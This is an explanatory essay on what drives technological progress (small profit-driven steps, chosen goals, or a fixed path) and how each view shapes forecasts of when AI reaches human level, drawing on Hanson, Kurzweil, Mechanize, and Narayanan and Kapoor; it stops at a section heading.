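# What drives technological progress, and what that implies for when AI reaches human level

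## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Human-level AI is AI that performs as well as people across a stated range of tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive, usually given as a probability for each year. The event has no precedent, so forecasters rely on beliefs about how technology advances in general. They need some idea of the driver, meaning whatever sets a technology's pace and direction. The driver might be profit, or a goal that a government or firm has chosen. Some people think pace and direction depend almost entirely on the order in which discoveries become possible.

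Forecasts of when AI will reach human level differ by centuries. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) collects replies from ten technologists and thinkers, most of whom answered the question of when computers would be as capable as the brain. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected that by 2029 computers would match and then quickly exceed people in the areas where people were still ahead. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected it to take about a century if engineers learn to emulate brains (copy their workings into software), and two to four centuries if they do not.

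Kurzweil and Hanson had the same public record of AI to work from. Kurzweil sees an exponential trend in technology, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns", and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that he thinks this trend makes the outcome both inevitable and near. Hanson's reasons, given in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), were that most innovation consists of many small advances and that earlier AI booms had also produced impressive demonstrations.

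The camps still disagree after nearly a decade of further results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and staff checked, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. ("Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is the more common name for human-level AI.) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) counts most forecasts of the past eighteen months as too slow, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still finds no clear evidence that settles the matter.

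### Three separate questions

Arguments about what drives technology tend to mix three questions that can be answered independently.

Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson, contrasts a few big improvements with a slow and steady trickle. The extreme case is a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If engineers normally make an engine 2 per cent faster each year and a new design makes it 50 per cent faster, that design is worth about twenty ordinary years. Some forecasts depend entirely on whether a discontinuity occurs. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, treats AI as an ordinary technology unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI systems that improve themselves.

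People can advance a technology for profit or to reach a chosen goal. When the motive is profit, firms make the improvements that buyers will pay for, so demand determines the technology's direction. When there is a chosen goal, someone specifies the result in advance and commits money and people until it exists, whether or not there is a market for it. The standard example is the Apollo programme, through which the United States government landed people on the Moon in 1969.

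Technological determinism here means that technologies arrive in roughly the same order and form regardless of anyone's choices. Its defenders point to multiple discovery, in which different people independently make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each invented the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. A technological trajectory, which is a weaker idea, is a direction in which a technology keeps improving over a long period. Transistors shrank for decades, but that could be because chipmakers kept choosing to shrink them. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs, argues for determinism. It claims that physical constraints and economic incentives fix the course of technology, and that choices only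 delay it.

| | Small or large advances? | Profit or a chosen goal? | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Mostly small | Profit | His argument does not need an answer |
| Mechanize | Its argument does not need an answer | Economic incentives | Yes, sooner or later |
| Apollo programme | Open: many small engineering steps led to one famous first | A chosen goal | Not by 1969, on the usual reading |
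| Ray Kurzweil | A smooth exponential | His argument does not need an answer | Yes |

The open cells matter as much as the full ones because they show where a position on one question leaves another unsettled. Mechanize could accept Hanson's view that progress comes in small steps and still claim that it is inevitable, and a firm seeking profit might still happen upon one enormous breakthrough. Kurzweil and Hanson both expect fairly smooth progress, but their dates for human-level AI are about a century apart because only Kurzweil expects progress to compound.

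### What a timeline consists of

A forecaster needs a measurable quantity, a level of it that represents human ability, and the rate at which it changes. Chess had all three. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. An Elo rating rises and falls with a player's results against other rated players. When Russell and Norvig extended the line, it reached the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him.

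Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no metric for progress towards a target as broad as human-level AI. Forecasters therefore have to choose a proxy, and their beliefs about what drives progress guide that choice, often without their saying so. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that people debating AI progress relied on different implicit models and rarely specified them well enough to test.

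Forecasters track different quantities depending on what they think drives progress. Hanson looks at what the world economy pays for. People earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers far more than AI. Writing in the early years of large language models, he said that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he uses this evidence to estimate a median date of roughly 2150 and almost rules out the next thirty years. Someone who believes that inventions appear as soon as their prerequisites exist will track those prerequisites, especially compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020; OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. A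 forecaster who thinks that commitment drives progress will track budgets and the number of researchers. Brundage notes that modellers of clean energy have used funding as a rough measure of effort.

Researchers can also measure AI systems directly. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 models were completing software tasks that would take a professional a full day. Another measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that the amount by which this factor exceeds one doubles every five months. The estimate is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, which the paper acknowledges they probably overestimate.

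The threshold is harder to defend than the quantity. Human level could mean that a system can work alone for a day, a month or a year. A working year of 2,000 hours is 250 times as long as a working day of 8 hours, a difference of about eight doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, choosing a year instead of a day delays the forecast by less than three years. If it doubles once a year, the delay is about eight years. For compute, modellers usually take the threshold from biology, such as an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Hanson's measure requires AI to receive a large share of all payment for work, which would happen well after the first capable system appears, because buyers have to want it, afford it and fit it into their businesses.

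Estimates of when AI will reach human level also depend heavily on whether progress is assumed to be linear or accelerating. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed in 2012 that his part of AI had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human abilities in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, but this calculation is sound only if progress is linear. Suppose a field has covered 10 per cent of the distance after twenty years. The remaining 90 per cent would take another 180 years if progress is linear, but only about 17 if the distance covered has been doubling every five years and continues to do so. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, from AI Impacts, reports that 67 per cent of respondents in a 2016 expert survey saw acceleration, as did 44 per cent in Hanson's own informal survey.

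Most of the rates in this field come from two regularities. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people also use the name for any steady improvement over time. Wright's law is the observation that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A forecaster using Moore's law in the broad sense needs only the date, while one using Wright's law must also predict how much people will make, which depends on how much they will want to buy or decide to fund. Even Moore's law is doubtful evidence that technology progresses without anyone steering it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that the American semiconductor industry's association wrote the curve into its official technology roadmap, after which chipmakers were at least partly aiming at it.

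A view about what drives progress also determines how wide a range of dates a forecast should cover. AI Impacts records an example from Hanson in which the average wait for human-level AI is two centuries. If it depends on one great advance that could come at any time, the chance of its arriving next year is half a per cent, which Hanson thought high enough to worry about. If it depends on many small steps, it will take about two centuries, give or take 10 per cent.

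A simple model shows where those figures come from. Suppose the distance consists of *N* equal steps, each arriving at random after the one before, and the total wait averages 200 years whatever *N* is. The standard deviation of the wait is then 200/√*N* years. With one step, it is 200 years, and the chance of arrival within a decade is about 5 per cent. With a hundred steps, it is 20 years, and arrival within a decade is almost impossible.

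Even if progress comes in small steps, a forecaster who cannot tell how much of the distance remains will have a wide spread of dates. Hanson's confidence in 2019 relied on the judgement that AI was not close to human level. Forecasts also depend on beliefs about how much control people have over technology. If bans and boycotts can only delay a technology, they mainly push the late end of the forecast later. If the date depends on whether governments or firms commit the money, no single distribution describes it well, and it makes more sense to give one date if they do and another if they do not. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because policymakers can use them to see what a decision would change.

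### What counts as human level

Three definitions of human-level AI are in wide use. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines outperform people at every task. The same surveys ask separately about "full automation of labor", which concerns every occupation. Some recent forecasting models instead estimate when AI could take over almost all remote cognitive work, meaning work a person does through a computer.

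The choice of threshold changes the forecast date. A forecaster who counts only remote work can ignore how slowly robots that climb ladders and change bandages are being developed. Requiring AI to do "every" task can also push the date back, because a single hard task can delay it, while "almost all" allows for exceptions. Brundage pointed out in 2015 that AI already vastly exceeded people in some areas, and with abilities so uneven there may be no single moment when machines reach human level.

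In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. Definitions alone do not explain this 69-year gap, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines, and elsewhere that the wording of a question affects the answer. Hanson, who had seen a similar gap in an earlier survey, told AI Impacts that people thinking about something abstract and far away become too confident in simple theories and neglect messy details. If he is right, part of the gap comes from how the questions were phrased, and neither date is very reliable to the nearest decade.

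Deployment does cause delays, however. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lag may be a poor guide. But Sarma and colleagues are right that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct.

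People who share a definition of human-level AI still disagree about when it will arrive. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines it as having all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics, as well as physical skill. In January 2026 he said such a system was five to ten years away; a few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) accepts the definition but expects no such system this decade.

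## The view that progress comes from many small advances made for profit

Most improvements that firms make for profit are small, because small changes cost less to try and pay back sooner. But when thousands of firms make them year after year, they can transform a technology. People who see AI this way expect it to improve gradually and to spread through the economy at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. They also doubt that one laboratory could reach human level far ahead of its rivals. It is less clear that they should expect human-level AI to arrive late, because that depends on how far AI still has to go.

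### Demand, bottlenecks and missing pieces

Jacob Schmookler, an American economist, gathered much of the evidence for the role of demand in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He compared US patents on equipment for industries such as railways with the amounts those industries invested. Patents and investment rose and fell together over many decades, but investment often rose or fell first. If inventions had been causing the investment booms, patents should have moved first. He also found that industries that invested more attracted more inventions. Even horseshoes fit the pattern, as American inventors kept patenting new designs through the late nineteenth century and lost interest only when engines began to replace horses.

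Demand cannot fully explain technological progress, because it explains which problems inventors work on better than which ones they solve. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974) that many strong demands go unmet for centuries. People had always wanted cures for infectious disease, but doctors could offer few until scientists understood bacteria.

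Rosenberg argued in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969) that a complicated machine or process usually has one part that holds back the rest, and that engineers work on that part because fixing it pays best. Once they fix it, something else becomes the bottleneck. Around 1900, for example, toolmakers began using a new steel that cut metal much faster. Existing machine tools were too weak to run at the new speeds, so manufacturers had to redesign the frames and gears.

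Bottlenecks also explain why a large insight can have a modest effect at first. Suppose a part takes ten hours to make, six of them spent cutting metal. Steel that cuts three times as fast reduces the six hours to two and the whole job to six, so the workshop produces two-thirds more. Even an infinitely fast cutter would leave four hours of other work, so it could only multiply output by 2.5. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster. To do better, someone has to improve the other parts of the job.

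Hanson made a similar point about ideas when he spoke to AI Impacts. He said that a fundamental insight usually needs many small matching insights before it works, which smooths the overall pace of progress. Machine learning also seems to progress smoothly. *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* describes this as puzzling, because the field has had few important advances and each should have produced a spike, yet performance in the most heavily worked areas has improved fairly evenly. One explanation in the post is that engineers can work on many parts of an AI system at once, including the chips, the code that runs on them and the settings that govern training. Another is that researchers make so many minor discoveries each year that good and bad luck largely cancel out. The post also notes that smooth progress can be fast.

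### Graphics chips

Video gamers paid for the chips that made modern AI practical. Drawing a game means repeating the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels, dozens of times a second, so from the 1990s firms such as Nvidia competed to sell graphics chips that could do many small calculations at once. Each generation only had to improve enough to make gamers upgrade. The same chips turned out to suit neural networks, because training one also consists largely of simple arithmetic repeated on an enormous scale. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use graphics chips for calculations other than graphics.

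In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, spent about a week training a network called AlexNet on two of Nvidia's gaming cards. It won that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15 per cent against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The large insight behind it, a training method called backpropagation, had been well known since 1986, but the smaller advances it needed took another quarter of a century: fast enough chips, a large enough collection of labelled photographs and several tricks that help large networks to learn.

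This is good evidence that ordinary commerce can pay for what AI needs, but weaker evidence that demand steers AI, because gamers wanted better graphics, not neural networks. Someone in 2005 who judged the prospects of neural networks by what customers were paying for them would have missed the improvement in graphics chips, which was the most important thing happening to the field. Nvidia also developed CUDA when few of its customers were asking for it. The commercial explanation fits better from Nvidia's 2023 financial year, when sales to data centres overtook sales to gamers and demand for AI began to fund the chips it needed.

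### Hanson's argument about AI

In 2019, Hanson assumed that future progress in AI would resemble past progress in computer science, and in technology generally, unless someone could show why it would not. He therefore asked how much past progress had come from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

The most concrete measure Hanson offered AI Impacts was citations, the number of times later papers refer to an earlier one. The most cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field, even mathematics, where people think a few powerful results matter most. He also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps account for only a small part of the total improvement. Neither example is conclusive. Researchers cite papers they find worth mentioning, so citations are a poor guide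 to how much a paper improved any machine. If the pattern is identical in every field, it may reflect how academics cite more than how discoveries happen. Hanson partly conceded this when he said that lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in large jumps, might vary between fields in some more fundamental sense.

He then considered AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best Go players. He agreed that it was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. Enthusiasm about AI had also risen in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, and each time people had pointed to demonstrations of things that machines could not do before. One would therefore expect impressive demonstrations whether or not human-level AI was near.

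Hanson argues that intelligence could be an exception, achieved through one great discovery, only if it were fundamentally simple. Something with ten parts might be simple, and each part would then be a large discovery, but something with 100,000 parts could not be. He suspects that academics favour the simple picture because they admire elegant theories and associate intelligence with the people who produce them. He thinks organisms and firms succeed through many small advantages, and that most of the value in any toolkit comes from specialised tools. He expects minds to work the same way.

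He applied this to human evolution too. Human and chimpanzee brains look much alike in fine detail, and he thinks modest improvements in watching, copying and controlling fine movements were enough to let people accumulate culture. But this example may hurt his case as much as it helps, because if a few modest changes took one species of ape past a threshold and let it eventually build cities and spacecraft, then small steps can have sudden and enormous effects.

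Language models are also hard to reconcile with the theory of specialised tools, because a single general training method has produced systems that translate, write programs and do mathematics. Hanson could answer that the model still contains specialised tools, and that training merely found them. But then engineers no longer have to discover the tools one at a time, and the slowness of doing so was much of the reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time.

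Hanson said what would change his mind. He wanted examples of single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. (His exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to advance very suddenly, began more than a decade before the interview and turned largely on such examples.)

### What small steps do to a forecast

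Believing that progress comes from small steps changes the spread of a forecast but doesn't directly change its average. The table extends the earlier comparison between one decisive step and a hundred equal, independent ones by adding a forecaster who expects a short wait.

| Average wait | Steps | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 1 | 200 years | About 5% |
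| 200 years | 100, averaging two years each | 20 years | Negligible |
| 5 years | 1 | 5 years | About 86% |
| 5 years | 100, averaging 18 days each | 6 months | Almost certain |

If the average wait for human-level AI is only five years and progress takes a hundred small steps, there is about a 95 per cent chance that it arrives between four and six years from now. Assuming many small steps therefore makes a forecaster more confident in the date she already expected, whether that date is early or late.

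Suppose instead that the steps are unequal. One great insight takes a hundred years on average, and 99 small steps that can only start afterwards take another hundred in total. The standard deviation rises to about a hundred years, but arrival within a decade is still all but impossible, because the small steps would take about a century even if someone had the insight tomorrow. A single breakthrough therefore cannot bring human-level AI early if a great deal of slow work must follow it, but it could if that work can be done beforehand. AlexNet, for example, relied on fast chips and labelled photographs that other people had already produced for their own reasons.

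The table also assumes that the forecaster knows the average wait. Suppose instead that she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is 200 years and a 20 per cent chance that it is eight, with a hundred small steps in either case. Her chance of human-level AI within ten years is then about 20 per cent, and the standard deviation is about 79 years. If μ stands for the average wait, which she does not know, and *N* for the number of steps, the variance of her forecast (the square of the standard deviation) is

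E[μ²]/*N* + Var(μ).

The first term is the effect of luck on individual steps, which shrinks as the number of steps grows. The second is her uncertainty about μ, which remains however many steps there are. A mistake about the remaining distance affects the whole forecast, as does a surge of funding that speeds up every step.

### The 2012 estimate

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he gave a paper at a conference on probability in AI and listened to the other talks to judge how far the field had come in two decades. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated about 27 per cent of the sentences as true and 8 per cent as describing something important in the video. Hanson considered this good work on a very hard problem.

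If progress continued at a steady pace, Hanson's guess of 5 to 10 per cent in twenty years would leave 180 to 380 years from 2012. He was less exact at the time, writing that there was probably at least a century to go and "maybe a great many centuries". A few colleagues with twenty years' experience roughly agreed with him, and he kept adding other people's answers until 2017. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick the areas that happened to do well.

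The answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5 per cent for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10 per cent for the representation of knowledge. Claire Cardie gave 20 per cent for language, which implies a century in total. Aaron Dollar gave less than 1 per cent for robots grasping objects, which implies more than 2,000 years. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as drawing up a timetable, had passed human level before the twenty years began. The date depends on which subfields human-level AI needs. If it needs all of them, the slowest one sets the date, and this method puts that date beyond the lifetime of anyone alive today.

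AI Impacts took the median subfield instead and applied Hanson's method to two sets of answers. His own sample of about fifteen experts gave 372 years from 2020. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gave 36. Hanson suggested that the difference might come from experience, since he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and the survey data partly support him:

| Time in the subfield (2016 survey) | Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
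|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Eight people are too few to settle much, and their median is still less than half of Hanson's. His sample also included subjects, such as reasoning by analogy, that the machine-learning survey left out. Newcomers may overrate recent progress, as Hanson would expect. But the same pattern would appear if everyone judged past progress accurately and progress had accelerated. Suppose a field covers 2 per cent of the distance in ten years and 8 per cent in the next ten. A researcher there throughout has seen 10 per cent in twenty years and calculates that 180 years remain. One who arrived halfway has seen about 8 per cent of what was left covered in ten years and calculates that about 112 years remain. Both are right about the past, but their estimates will be too long if the acceleration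 continues.

"Current rates of progress" also depended on rapidly improving hardware. Between 1992 and 2012, the computing power researchers could buy for the same money doubled about ten times, roughly a thousandfold increase. If every 10 per cent of the distance needs another thousandfold increase, the remaining 90 per cent needs a factor of 10²⁷. At 5 per cent per twenty years, the factor is 10⁵⁷. Hardware cannot plausibly improve that much, so the extrapolation must fail somewhere. Either progress will slow when chips stop improving, which would make Hanson's dates too early, or the last part of the distance will need much less extra computing than the experts' percentages imply. Evolution is evidence for the second possibility, since it produced human brains with far less computation than either figure would provide.

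### Whether anyone can judge the distance

The more basic objection to Hanson's method is that nobody can know what share of the distance a field has covered. Progress in language has no natural unit, and researchers who have never seen human-level AI do not know what remains to be discovered. The experts' answers partly support this objection. In 2013 Cardie thought work on language had come 20 per cent of the way in two decades, and three years later Henry Kautz put it at 10 per cent.

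Hanson replies that some people can judge the distance much better than others. A researcher with twenty years' experience can list the simplifications that made Go manageable, such as fixed rules and a clear winner, and knows how many problems lack them, while an outsider who sees AlphaGo win may conclude that machines will soon do everything. Hanson distrusts people's judgement of anything abstract and distant, so he would rather ask a researcher how far her own subfield has come than when machines will match people. She remembers the obstacles in her subfield.

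A rough estimate would also be enough for his argument. If researchers can tell only that they are about halfway, and the first half took many decades, they have good reason to doubt that the second half will take five years. His argument would be weaker if they had no idea how far they had to go, as he acknowledged to AI Impacts, because human-level AI could then arrive at more or less any time.

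This is a reasonable defence against people who are easily impressed. It is less convincing when a field changes its methods, because experienced researchers know how hard their problems were with the old methods. Hanson accepts that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools and incentives stay similar. His own respondents gave a hint that the tools were changing. Four of them reported acceleration, and three of the four, answering in 2015 and 2016, dated it to the previous five years or less. In those years, neural networks trained on graphics chips took over much of the field. Neither Hanson's calculation nor AI Impacts' allows for the speed-up.

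Hanson's later forecast, which put the median date at about 2150, relied less on judgements of how far AI is from human level. He now thinks that people, himself included, make such judgements badly. In 1983, as a graduate student in physics, he read about dramatic demonstrations of AI, and he left for Silicon Valley believing that machines would soon overtake people. AI's small share of the world's income gave him a measure that did not depend on such judgements. But customers pay for a technology after it works, so a method can come close to working while earning almost nothing, as the history of graphics chips illustrates.

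The date of 2150 is also somewhat earlier than the 2012 arithmetic allows, since 180 years from 2012 is 2192. One reason may be that Hanson thinks brain emulations are slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first, and he has given shorter estimates for emulations. He does not expect the slow pace to last once machines reach human level. Factories today can produce goods worth their own cost within a few months, but they need human workers, who take decades to raise. Once factories can make workers as capable as people, he expects the world economy to double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

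### When adoption sets the pace

Hanson's more recent writing focuses on how long it takes to put an invention to use. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, apparently from 2025, he classes AI as a general-purpose technology (GPT), the economists' term for a technology, such as steam or electricity, that has uses throughout the economy. Such technologies have taken decades to show large effects, because firms had to reorganise their work and invest in whatever else the technology required. He counts four cycles of enthusiasm for automation since 1900, each rising and falling with the stock market. The first three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expected the fourth to end soon. He also thinks a falling population might halt innovation before AI transforms the economy.

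In the same essay, Hanson admits that he no longer follows the technical details closely and says he does not need to. Reasoning from past cases is attractive because it lets a forecaster skip those details, but that also makes it risky. Three completed cycles are very few, and someone who ignores the details would make the same forecast even for a cycle that turned out differently.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the fullest version of this argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published in April 2025 and have extended several times since. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming in a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers develop language models, and companies turn them into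 products such as code editors. Early users then make simple apps for themselves, and much later society adapts, perhaps to a world in which everyone's software is personal. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and a better model removes only some of them.

Electricity took so long to benefit factories partly because owners had to change the layout and train their workers differently. Safety concerns can slow adoption further, as they did with self-driving cars, which needed years of testing on real roads after the first impressive demonstrations. Many people can also use a technology without using it much. The 2025 essay cited a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

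In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They reject the reading, which is common, that the original essay predicts AI will stop improving, and they were surprised when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 brought them new supporters. By their own account, a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against their thesis. The thesis is therefore compatible with human-level AI, as measured by tests, arriving in almost any year. The meaning of "slow" has also changed. *Lab vs. Life*, which examines the essay's assumptions, remarks that before ChatGPT most people would have thought transformation within decades quite fast.

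Software engineering is a hard test for this view, because AI is unusually good at it, programmers have adopted AI quickly, and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that no level of AI capability will cause mass layoffs of engineers. They compare an engineer's job to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that works for the people who need it. AI speeds up the middle layer. The arithmetic is the same as for the metal workshop. If deciding and delivering take 60 per cent of an engineer's week, writing the code instantly would let her finish only about 1.7 times as much.

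The argument then depends on whether the 60 per cent stays with people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better models alone will not move it to AI. Their evidence is that mass layoffs have not followed so far, but this is better evidence about present systems than about ones that could find out what a customer wants and check their own results. Steam engines and electric motors could not help to reorganise the factories that bought them, whereas AI might do some of that work. The guide partly answers this by noting that some delays come from institutions that cannot agree to change, and a more capable machine does not settle a disagreement about who should pay. Air traffic control systems, for example, still run on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost.

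Slow adoption would delay human-level AI only if it also slowed research. On a strict version of the profit-driven view, it would, because companies that must fund each new model from sales of the last one cannot improve their models much faster than customers adopt them. So far, AI companies have not had to do this because investors have funded them in advance. Research can therefore run ahead of adoption for as long as investors believe the customers will come.

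## The view that technology follows a path of its own

People who hold that technology follows a path of its own think the decisions of particular firms and governments matter little in the long run. On this view, if investors lose faith in one AI company, another will normally find the money and build much the same thing a little later. Ray Kurzweil infers such a path from long-run curves. The economists Giovanni Dosi, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described a shorter-lived path, which lasts while engineers share the same methods. The founders of Mechanize derive a path from physics and competition. Using any of these theories to predict when AI will reach human level also requires an estimate of how much computing that takes.

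### Kurzweil's chain of curves

A single technology usually improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts this but argues that a new technology takes over each time an old one runs out, so overall progress stays exponential. For computing, his main example, he plotted how much calculation $1,000 bought with each of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines progressed from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits, and Moore's law covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected chipmakers to run out of room to shrink transistors by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat ones.

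His curve was steeper than an ordinary exponential. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate grows exponentially.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, contains the model behind the claim. Let *V* be the amount of computing a dollar buys, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the money people spend on computing. Then

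*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Better knowledge makes better computers, and people use those computers to gain more knowledge. If spending stays constant, knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, so does the growth rate.

The model assumes that discoveries do not get harder. If they do, then with constant spending knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *W*ᵃ, where *a* is less than one. If *a* is one half, for example, knowledge grows only as the square of time. If *a* were two instead, knowledge would become infinite on a particular date. Kurzweil considers exponents above one, and doubts that knowledge could become infinite when matter and energy are finite, but he leaves out exponents below one, for which there is some evidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025)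 cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

Kurzweil also assumes that people will keep spending exponentially more on computing. The path he describes therefore depends on commerce as much as the profit-driven view does, although he treats the spending as part of the trend rather than as something that might stop.

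He also claims, more broadly, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This claim is much weaker than the one about computers, because we have records of what a computer cost in 1960 and how fast it ran, but no unit for measuring progress in general.

### Engineers' shared methods

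Dosi made a more modest claim in *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories* (1982). Engineers in a field usually agree on which problems matter and on which materials and principles to use to solve them. He called this agreement a paradigm and the line of improvement that follows from it a trajectory.

In *In Search of Useful Theory of Innovation* (1977), Nelson and Winter gave the example of the DC-3, an American airliner of the 1930s. It established the all-metal, low-winged aircraft with piston engines, and for more than two decades designers mostly made such aircraft larger and gave them better engines. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter explained such persistence partly by the routines of firms, which tend to look for improvements close to what they already know how to do.

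As Dosi pointed out, shared methods can also blind engineers to alternatives. By Barnett and colleagues' account, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937, when the DC-3 had been in service for about a year. The technology that would replace piston airliners therefore already existed when most designers had only begun to develop them. A forecaster who extended the trend in piston airliners would have done well for twenty years and then missed the switch to jets.

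Chips followed such a trajectory, partly because chipmakers were trying to keep up with Moore's law. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, adds that computer companies that fell behind the usual pace lost business. This is a reason to trust the trend for the next few years but not for the next forty.

Dosi did not think the path was inevitable. In his account, companies and institutions such as the United States military first help decide which methods are adopted, and those methods then guide engineers.

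### Mechanize's argument from constraints and incentives

Barnett and colleagues think that even the choice of methods is mostly an illusion. One of their arguments is that every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding, so the order of discovery is largely fixed. They support this with cases in which different people made the same discovery independently, and with a comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish. The two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both had irrigated farms, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

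The comparison is much better evidence that societies develop technologies in the same order than that they develop them at the same time. When Cortés landed, Old World smiths had been making iron for well over two thousand years, and the Aztecs had not begun. If two societies can follow the same sequence millennia apart, a forecaster can't work out when a technology will arrive just from knowing that it comes next.

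The Mechanize founders also argue that competition makes some technologies hard to refuse. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were substitutes at a similar price, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, so several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The founders put AI in the same class as the weapons, since a country that refused it would fall far behind the others. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them, because a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

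Human cloning is the hardest case for this view, because scientists could probably do it and nobody has. Defenders of the view answer that a clone takes decades to grow up and so offers no quick advantage, and that only one generation has passed. This answer reconciles the theory with the example, but it limits the theory to technologies that offer large, quick advantages and sets no deadline for the others to appear. A rebuttal published by the Cosmos Institute calls the belief "more akin to faith than law".

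### How the 2020s, 2029 and 2045 come out

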